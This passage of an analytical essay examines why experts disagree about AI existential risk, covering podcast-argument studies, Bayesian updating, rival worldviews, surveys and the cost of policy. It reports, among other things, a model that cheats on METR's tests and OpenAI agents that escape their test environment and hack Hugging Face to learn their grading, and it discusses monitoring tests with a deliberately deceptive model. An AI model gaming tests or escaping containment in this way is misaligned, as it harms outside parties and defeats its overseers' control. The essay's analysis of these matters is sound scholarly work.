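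| Improvement | Better systems are more controllable, and therefore safer | A system that modifies itself can store code elsewhere, so nobody can guarantee how it will behave | Causal | Follows from pace |
| Analogy | Turbojets became safe through decades of refinement | Permanent control is like perpetual motion, which is impossible | Causal | Follows from pace |

Yampolskiy's chain has eight premises, and all of them appear in the table. LeCun's has 15, eight of which Yampolskiy's chain doesn't address. For example, LeCun says that language models give no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer, and that personal AI assistants will filter out attempts at persuasion much as spam filters block spam. The claim about weapons is factual and researchers can test it, and people who worry about misuse would contest it. But Yampolskiy's chain doesn't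 mention weapons, so the study records no disagreement. This must happen often, because opponents tend to cite different facts, and it is probably part of the reason the figure for factual disputes is low.

Pace is the most important root of disagreement in the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, but also the least convincing. Both could be right about it, because superintelligence could emerge gradually and still end up modifying itself in a world with malevolent people in it. The "history" root looks mislabelled, because it is closer to a causal disagreement than a factual one. Yampolskiy can accept that countermeasures followed earlier inventions and still argue that we can learn little from past recoveries about a failure that leaves nobody to recover.

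Even the two conclusions may be compatible. An engineer can call a bridge safe while admitting that nobody can guarantee it will stand forever. LeCun argues that the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy that no guarantee is possible, so they may partly disagree about how much safety is enough, which is a question of values. Truong and colleagues see no clash of values between them because both men treat extinction as unacceptable. No doubt both do, but none of the 23 premises in the two chains is a value judgment, and the chains don't show how large a risk either man would accept for AI's benefits.

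The comparison is still useful because two of its three sources of disagreement concern whether people could recover from a serious failure, a much narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone. One could ask LeCun what happens if a rogue system strikes before good systems detect it, and ask Yampolskiy why the first serious failure has to be total.

### How much weight the study can bear

Fridman chooses his guests, and many of them are famous. Their arguments are worth studying because they reach a large audience, but the results don't describe voters or the thousands of researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys. LeCun and Yampolskiy also spoke in separate episodes, so neither could answer the other or correct a misunderstanding. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so the effective sample is much smaller than 7,477. The researchers account for this by resampling the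 193 underlying conclusions when they calculate their intervals.

The podcast records what people say in public. Truong and colleagues assume that speakers try to be coherent, but not that they are sincere. A guest who distrusts technology companies, or owns shares in one, will probably offer a causal argument on air even if that is the real reason for their opinion. The study therefore shows where the speakers' arguments differ, which may not be why the speakers disagree.

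Using language models as coders raises a harder problem. Two doctoral students drew up their own chains from 30 of the summaries and then examined the 200 chains that the models had extracted from them. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. That check covers only the extraction of arguments, but the headline percentages also depend on later steps. For those, the paper reports how often the models agreed with one another. DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict in 74.2% of cases on existential risk, and both matched the final verdict on whether a divergence was a root in 72.5%. Models trained on similar text may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

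There is some reason to suspect that the podcast study overcounted disagreements over causes. The earlier version of the paper mentions a 2023 experiment in which language models diagnosed the source of a conflict from a short description. They did nearly as well as people, but attributed conflicts to differences over causes too often. Those were older models doing a simpler task, but a similar bias would produce the pattern in the podcast study, where causal disagreements exceeded their base rate in all three debates analysed: existential risk, jobs, and AI companionship. The result for forecasts looks more reliable, because disagreements over forecasts were far above their base rate on existential risk and jobs but slightly below it on companionship.

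Even a large bias would not make values the most common root of disagreement over existential risk. If a quarter of the roots classed as causal were really disputes about values, values would account for about 21% of roots, which is above their base rate, but causes would still account for 30% and forecasts for 26%.

The researchers anticipate the objection that speakers leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts would miss disagreements over values. They reply that their method recovers implied premises too, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found. They also cite the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long collaboration between concerned participants and sceptics, which likewise found that causal models and forecasts were central to the disagreement. The first reply is only partly convincing. A model filling a gap in an argument will tend to supply the most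 obvious value, such as that extinction is bad, which nobody disputes. It is less likely to recover a speaker's view of how much risk is tolerable. The method can detect conflicts over values when people voice them, since it attributed 29.6% of the roots of disagreement to values in the companionship debate, where they plainly matter.

Another weakness is that the five types include no separate category for disagreement about standards of evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses and are unfounded speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI system finds security flaws, reaches computers that people watch less closely, and improves itself there unobserved. The models classified one root of their disagreement, whether such arguments have testable content, as factual. Truong and colleagues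 acknowledge that this is partly a dispute about what counts as evidence, and that their scheme does not separate such disputes from others. In several other pairs, such disputes were classified as disagreements about values. Fogelin called disagreements of this kind deep, and their frequency cannot be determined from the published percentages.

### When a fact depends on the scoring rule

A factual claim may also contain a definition that nobody notices until it matters. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6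 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

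The 11.3-hour figure, which is about the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is the most useful one for an employer who needs the work done as instructed. The 270-hour figure counts any route to the result as a success. Neither figure measures what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without cheating, because it may or may not have needed the shortcuts it took. For someone worried about loss of control, the frequency of cheating may matter more than any time horizon.

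In Truong and colleagues' scheme, "GPT-5.6 Sol can do 11-hour tasks" would be a factual premise, but someone who rejects it might only be rejecting METR's definition of success. Few measurements depend this much on a definition, and the three rules would give similar results for a model that rarely cheated. METR also had a standard rule before it ran the test, which made it harder for anyone to choose the figure that suited them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information, but METR still reported the cheating in it.

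### Untested assumptions in the risk literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that academic work on existential risk from AI takes too many of its premises for granted. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly work, and found 233 items. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, such as those that mentioned the subject only in passing, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

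Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Many of these assumed that such states would appear once algorithms became powerful enough, an assumption philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades. Calculated probabilities were also very common. One paper proposed 5% as the minimum standard for acceptable risk, and another suggested that building on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. They thought such numbers make guesswork look precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment and political conditions on which AI development depends. One exception was the work of David Thorstad, who argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence would hit physical limits and diminishing returns from research.

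The complaint about numbers is fair when a paper gives no reason for its figure. Leaving out material conditions is also a flaw, especially in forecasts of a sudden leap to superintelligence, since a system that improves itself within days would have to use the hardware already available.

The criticism about consciousness applies less widely. Bareis and colleagues have shown that some papers make a weak argument that relies on consciousness, but the stronger argument about loss of control requires a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, whether or not it feels anything. None of Yampolskiy's eight premises mentions consciousness, and four of Fridman's guests argued that a superintelligence need not be conscious.

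They conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible possibilities that policymakers should prioritize. That doesn't follow from their evidence, because a claim can be true even if many of its defenders argue for it badly. They also mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts, so readers cannot tell how common each fault is. As they acknowledge, their two indexes do not cover every view in the field. Much experimental work on how AI models misbehave appears in preprints and company reports, and the search took place nearly two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. The review also makes at least one odd claim about the dispute, listing Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policymaking.

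Bareis and colleagues selected only papers focused on existential risk, so they could not check whether sceptics support their premises any better. LeCun's claim that good AI systems will defeat rogue ones is also untested at the scale that matters. The review is a good reason to distrust a precise probability from this literature, and to ask anyone who predicts a sudden takeover where the computing power would come from. It has little bearing on misuse, because a group that used AI to help design a pathogen would not need the AI to be conscious or to become suddenly more capable.

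## The same evidence read in different ways

People who agree about what happened can still disagree about how much it should change anyone's mind. How much it should depends partly on how probable they thought a catastrophe was beforehand, and partly on how much the event would surprise them if no catastrophe were coming. Two people can differ on both points without either reasoning badly.

### Bayes' rule and two starting points

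Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

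In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between people concerned about AI risk and sceptics, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Suppose a person from each group holds that group's median view, and both see an event that they consider three times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each should triple their odds. The concerned person's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. The sceptic's rise from about 0.0012 to 0.0036, a probability of about 0.36%. Although both have followed the same rule, the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 20 percentage points to more than 42.

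The table shows what happens if more evidence of the same strength arrives.

| Pieces of evidence | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 42.9% | 0.36% | 42.5 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 1.1% | 68.2 |
| 3 | 87.1% | 3.1% | 84.0 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 8.9% | 86.4 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 22.6% | 75.8 |

The sceptic needs about five pieces of evidence to pass 20%, where the concerned person started. The concerned person's odds are about 208 times the sceptic's in every row, so by that measure the two stay equally far apart. But the difference between their probabilities widens until the fourth piece and only then begins to narrow. Someone who tracked the dispute by that difference would think that good evidence was driving them apart.

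The five pieces have to be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. If agents from one company break out of the same badly isolated test environment twice, the two events share a cause, and the second adds little new evidence.

The table also assumes that both people accept a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sceptic thinks the evidence was equally likely either way, the sceptic's ratio is 1 and their estimate stays at 0.12% however many such events occur, while the concerned person's estimate reaches 98% after five. More such events won't resolve the disagreement, so the two would do better to discuss why the sceptic would have expected the events anyway.

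Under Bayes' rule, people cannot count every outcome in their favour. Suppose a break-in has a 60% chance of happening if the catastrophe is on its way and a 20% chance if it isn't, a ratio of three. The chances of no break-in are then 40% and 80%, a ratio of one half, so if none happens, the concerned person must lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 11%. A person who finds a break-in alarming but learned nothing from the months without one is violating the rule, as is a sceptic who took comfort in the quiet months and then calls the break-in irrelevant.

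Few people state their likelihood ratios, but a revised estimate sometimes implies one. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. This implies that he treated what he had learned as 8 to 19 times more likely if AI will not cause extinction than if it will, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which reports his change of mind, argues that some of the biggest problems are still far from solved.

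### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Whether an event surprises someone depends largely on their wider view of how AI will develop. Two such views appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025, and much of the later debate has been between their authors. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) thinks the most urgent arguments about AI policy come down to whether people regard AI as a normal technology.

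*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Thomas Larsen. The group expects AI companies to hand AI research over to AI systems, so that each generation helps build a more capable one. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in mid-2025, it expected this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that earlier judgments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. Slow adoption by hospitals or courts makes little difference to the group's forecast, because the adoption that drives its scenario takes place inside the AI companies, which face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use the technology. The group thinks a company that has a superintelligence can use it to get past other obstacles, for instance by influencing the officials who are in the way.

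They do not predict a sudden jump, but they argue that progress without jumps can still be dangerous. Every point on the face of Everest is only slightly higher than the one next to it, they write, but nobody would want to ski down it. They also doubt that there is a natural limit on how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the slow development probably reflects how inefficiently today's systems learn from data.

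Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the other view. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people could control. They mean "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction for the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat AI.

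Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the argument as a claim about causes, in which a long chain of steps separates a more capable model from an effect on society. Developers first have to turn the model into a useful product, then users have to learn to work with it, and organizations and laws often have to change as well. Each step can happen only so fast, and the last can be very slow. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The benefits and harms of AI arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve their own design, because most of the obstacles lie outside the systems.

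The two groups also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment, by monitoring systems and limiting what they can reach, and they don't think this is especially hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that such control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but compares controlling anything much more capable to defending against a foreign intelligence service. Good passwords keep out ordinary criminals, but a spy agency also has to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy.

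These worldviews are frames in Schön and Rein's sense, because each makes different facts seem important. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found it disappointing, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. They told their new readers that this made no sense, because their thesis concerns how slowly AI's effects will spread, and neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's confidence in it. In Bayesian terms, they give both events a likelihood ratio of about 1. AI 2027, by contrast, treats signs that models are getting better at AI research as among the most important evidence there is.

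The two groups disagree even about how to interpret data on current AI use. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions as evidence that AI is spreading without waiting for hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked about different things, and a better one could probably establish how many doctors use AI and for what. But it would not settle the groups' main disagreement, which is whether the boldest users or the most cautious institutions determine how fast AI spreads.

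Another example is a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, described what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor say that his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate" but that those about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which he has conceded. It seems fair to take this record either as a good reason to trust his next technical forecast or as a good reason to doubt that anyone can foresee how AI will affect society.

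### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Many readers have looked for a position halfway between the two worldviews. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly difficult because each worldview is a set of causal claims that support one another, so someone who takes a few claims from each may end up with contradictory beliefs. For the same reason, they say that if their own worldview is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale. They add that comparing AI to electricity would be called sceptical only in Silicon Valley, so people who want a moderate view may find that Narayanan and Kapoor's already is one.

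Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how the two groups talk past each other. The AI 2027 team asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and treats the lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such detailed scenarios make sense only within the other group's worldview, because in theirs the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, considers self-improving AI a crux of the disagreement and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They had said little about it because they think the bottlenecks lie elsewhere.

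Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar misunderstanding with Alexander about human ability. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so in their view better AI also improves human performance. They read his reply several times and still could not tell where they disagreed with him.

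This explains the failed conversations well, but it proves less about middle positions than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A person who doesn't know which causal account is right can give each a probability and arrive at an intermediate estimate of the risk without contradiction. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, and that it is coherent to accept one set and doubt the other. Doing so would already be a middle position. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so whether it does matters to them more than their exchange with Alexander implies. The two sides have since written a joint essay on what they agree about.

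### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field looked for similar differences among AI experts in general. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

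Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI. The opposite view, AI as an "uncontrollable agent", holds that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These patterns are only tendencies in a small sample.

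The statement about turning AI off is the clearest example of how a person's picture of AI can make a conclusion look obvious. Someone who thinks of AI as software will take an off switch for granted, while someone who thinks of it as an agent with goals will expect it to have a reason to stop people from using the switch. Field also asked when society should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On average, people who wanted it built soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 out of 5, and people who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8.

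Field then tested how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the field's name for the idea behind the most common pessimistic argument on Fridman's podcast, that a capable system will protect itself and seek resources whatever its final goal. In Field's results, 63% of the experts had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and so did 70% of the academics. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it.)

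Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement. Field found a larger difference for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. Of the respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The 15% is about four people, because fewer than a quarter of the sample knew the term that well.

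Field suggests that some scepticism may stem from unfamiliarity with AI safety research more than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but the correlation between familiarity and concern doesn't establish it. Concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about how it might go wrong. A person's career could also explain both. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship for people in that field, and they would know its terms and take its concerns seriously whether or not one caused the other. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term for the idea that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced systems, but 51% agreed with the idea.

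Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could conclude with equal justification that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. This survey alone is not enough evidence to accept one of these explanations and reject the other.

Only the study's experiment could have shown a cause. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings. Three argued that advanced technology is dangerous, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and strongly contrasting texts had similar effects. One might expect Russell's explanation to have changed more minds if ignorance were the main source of scepticism, but the experiment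 could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, and a single short passage is a weak form of education.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human help, could break into computer systems. The agents had instructions to attempt advanced attacks, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards a released product would have. It expected them to work separately, without internet access. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. They found a way to communicate, divided up the work and got onto the internet. Hundreds of them then hacked Hugging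 Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. People on every side of the dispute accept most of this.

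Many people who were already worried about AI risk saw the incident as the kind of event they had been predicting. Nate Soares called it "GPT's first felony" (quoted in Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*). Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the AI had tried to cheat on its test and launched an attack at the level of a nation state. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, summarize a common argument among safety researchers that more capable agents will learn to reason covertly, so such incidents will become more frequent and more damaging.

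In the Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, described this as mainly a public-relations story and traced it to a campaign that OpenAI began in 2019, when it announced its GPT-2 model. He argued that by calling its products dangerous, the company implies that they are powerful and deserve investment. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts the blame from the company to the model. Three months after OpenAI announced the incident, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) concluded in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly, and that the first, panicked reactions had done lasting damage.

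Some people fit neither group. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the test had "stacked the deck" and that the system had formed no goal of its own. He still called the incident a wake-up call and wanted the industry to slow down or pause. Dean Ball, who has doubted that anyone can foresee AI's course in detail and now works for OpenAI, found it exceptionally troubling that the agents had operated undetected for weeks. He worried even more about criminals who might deploy such swarms on purpose. Both sceptics took the event very seriously, but not because they expected a machine to turn against humanity.

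Several sceptics stress that the agents had no will of their own. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. This objection, like the one Bareis and colleagues raised about consciousness, misses the main argument about loss of control. Agents that break into another company to do well on a test are pursuing something their developers did not intend, whether or not they want anything. The essay itself accepts that software can do terrible damage without autonomy.

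A better sceptical argument is that OpenAI told its agents to hack, removed safeguards and sealed the test environment badly, so one might expect a break-out even if AI never becomes a threat to humanity. The likelihood ratio would then be near 1. But it is easy to call an event unsurprising after it has happened. Anyone who makes this argument should be able to say that in June 2026 they would have expected hundreds of agents to organize themselves and attack an outside company, and a leading developer to fail to prevent it.

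Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they did not expect all of this. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to accidents during testing. They still regard the incident mainly as a security failure that known methods would have prevented. They also think it supports one of their predictions, that dangerous behaviour would become apparent while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The investigator who feared that there might be no further warning drew roughly the opposite conclusion on that point.

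Their argument about warnings is weak because people only learn about the break-outs that somebody detects. Clumsy agents are easier to detect, so the known cases would look clumsy even if more skilful ones had gone unnoticed. Detection has also been patchy. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how an independent researcher in Germany found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and apparently tested the company's defences as early as May. OpenAI missed the significance of such signals at the time.

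People who are already worried about catastrophe should also be careful not to read too much into the incident. Those who had long expected agents to break rules in pursuit of a score would have expected it in most futures, including ones that turn out well. Suppose they thought an incident like this had a 95% chance of happening by now if a catastrophe is on its way and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so a 20% estimate of catastrophe should rise only to about 28%. The incident is strong evidence for narrower claims, such as that agents can carry out a complex intrusion without a person directing each step. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a great deal else would have to go wrong.

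The two explanations imply different things about the future. If poor security was the main cause, break-outs should become rare at companies that isolate and monitor their agents properly. If the safety researchers are right, more capable agents will find ways around those measures and leave fewer traces. Counting reported incidents would not show which explanation is right, because better monitoring raises the count and better concealment lowers it. Redwood Research has tried a more direct test. It had GPT-4 act as a deceptive model and insert hidden flaws into code, then checked whether various safeguards could detect them. If companies repeated this with each new model and published the detection rate, a steady fall would count against Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism that control can keep pace with capability. A stable rate should reassure some of the concerned, though those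 who expect a treacherous turn could object that a model told to act deceptively may be easier to catch than one that really is deceptive.

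## Disagreement over values and the burden of proof

Even if everyone in the dispute agreed that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century was 1%, some would call that an emergency and others a risk worth taking for what AI could do for medicine. No experiment could show which of them was right. They would also disagree about which side has to prove its case while the evidence is inconclusive.

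### When a gap in probability matters for policy

A disagreement over probability leads to a disagreement over policy only if the policy has a certain range of costs. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, c the cost of a measure against it, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L, but society also pays c. The measure is therefore worth taking if p(1 − r)L + c is less than pL, which simplifies to:

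p > c ÷ (rL)

The table applies this threshold to a measure that removes a tenth of the risk. It uses the median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, which were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. It also shows the cost per American if the catastrophe would kill everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies value a life at around $10 million.

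| Cost of the measure | Cost per American | Threshold | Person at 0.12% | Person at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 of the loss | $100 | 0.01% | accepts | accepts |
| 1/1,000 of the loss | $10,000 | 1% | rejects | accepts |
| 1/20 of the loss | $500,000 | 50% | rejects | rejects |

The two disagree only about measures that cost between 0.012% and 2% of the loss, or between $1,200 and $200,000 per American. A long pause in AI development might well fall within that wide range. A rule requiring companies to report break-ins would surely cost far less than $1,200 a person, though it might also remove far less than a tenth of the risk.

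Some of the sceptics in the collaboration made much the same point. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, quote one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Those probabilities are close to the groups' median forecasts for the death of more than 60% of humanity, which were 1% and 32%. By the formula, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking at either probability if it costs less than 0.1% of the loss, as this participant's view implies. If it costs 1% of the loss, it is worth taking at a 25% risk but not at a 1% risk.

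These remarks don't represent every sceptic. The group's final forecasts of existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. At the low end, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about $1 per American.

Jones asks how much a society should spend in total. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives. He assumes that a 1% increase in spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1% over two decades, and that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8% of national income. The sceptics' risk estimate of 0.12% would give about 0.2%, which overstates the spending their forecast supports because it covers the whole century rather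 than two decades.

In his full model, the best level of spending is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP with baseline settings and over 8% on average across many simulations. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The model's weak point is how effective the spending would be, which nobody has measured. His baseline assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the risk that money can eliminate, and there is no evidence for that figure or for a very different one.

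### What the formula leaves out

The threshold formula treats the cost, c, as a known sum, but many of the costs of regulating AI are side effects. For example, licensing may concentrate power in a few companies, and a pause may delay useful medical research. People who use the formula have to put a price on these effects and add it to c.

A measure can also increase a different risk. A pause in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead, or leave people without an AI-designed vaccine in the next pandemic. For the person who puts the risk at 0.12%, a measure that removes a tenth of it lowers it by only 0.012 percentage points. If the measure raises the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by the same amount, it achieves nothing. For the person who puts the risk at 20%, the measure lowers it by two percentage points, so they can overlook small side effects. Sceptics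 therefore have good reason to worry about drawbacks that seem trivial to people who are more concerned.

The value of r is also uncertain. If a measure is equally likely to remove a tenth of the risk or do nothing, the expected share removed is 5% and the threshold doubles. If it is equally likely to reduce or increase the risk by a tenth, the expected share removed is zero and no probability of catastrophe would justify the measure.

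People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe (p) often also disagree about how much of that risk a measure would remove (r). According to the Cosmos Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky dismisses model evaluations, alignment work and research into what happens inside AI models as inadequate distractions. Someone who puts the risk at 99% but thinks a measure would remove only a hundredth of it should value that measure about as much as someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks it would remove a tenth. The most pessimistic people are therefore not always the strongest supporters of moderate regulation.

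### Future people, present harms and delayed benefits

The size of the loss L depends on whose lives we count. If we include everyone who would otherwise be born, it could be thousands of times larger than the loss to people now alive. Longtermism, the view that the long-run future should have great weight in our decisions, makes it larger still. Whether we count future people can therefore matter more than the entire gap between the groups' probabilities. If counting them multiplies the loss by a thousand, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and counts them should be willing to pay six times as much for the same measure as a concerned person who puts it at 20% and doesn't.

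Shulman and Thornley object to a prominent longtermist argument because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument and don't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI while giving future generations no weight. If they are right, people who disagree about longtermism can still agree that present spending is too low, though they may disagree about how far to raise it.

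Other people want to give priority to the harms that AI causes now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one argument for this. AI could threaten humanity's existence only because of human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat. Society has other reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover. The paper notes that the last step is open to debate, and it does look weak. Somebody has to find out which frailties matter most, and studying how a takeover might happen is one way to do that. But people who accept this reply could still disagree over values. They might agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a government owes more to someone whom a faulty system wrongs today than to someone who might die in 2060.

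Slower development also harms people. The accelerationists around Marc Andreessen regard faster technological progress as a moral duty, because delay holds back life-saving discoveries. Whether a delay is worth it depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay held up advances that would have saved a tenth of them, six million more people would die, or about 0.07% of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. That means removing less than half a percent of the risk for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, but about 60% of it for someone who puts it at 0.12%.

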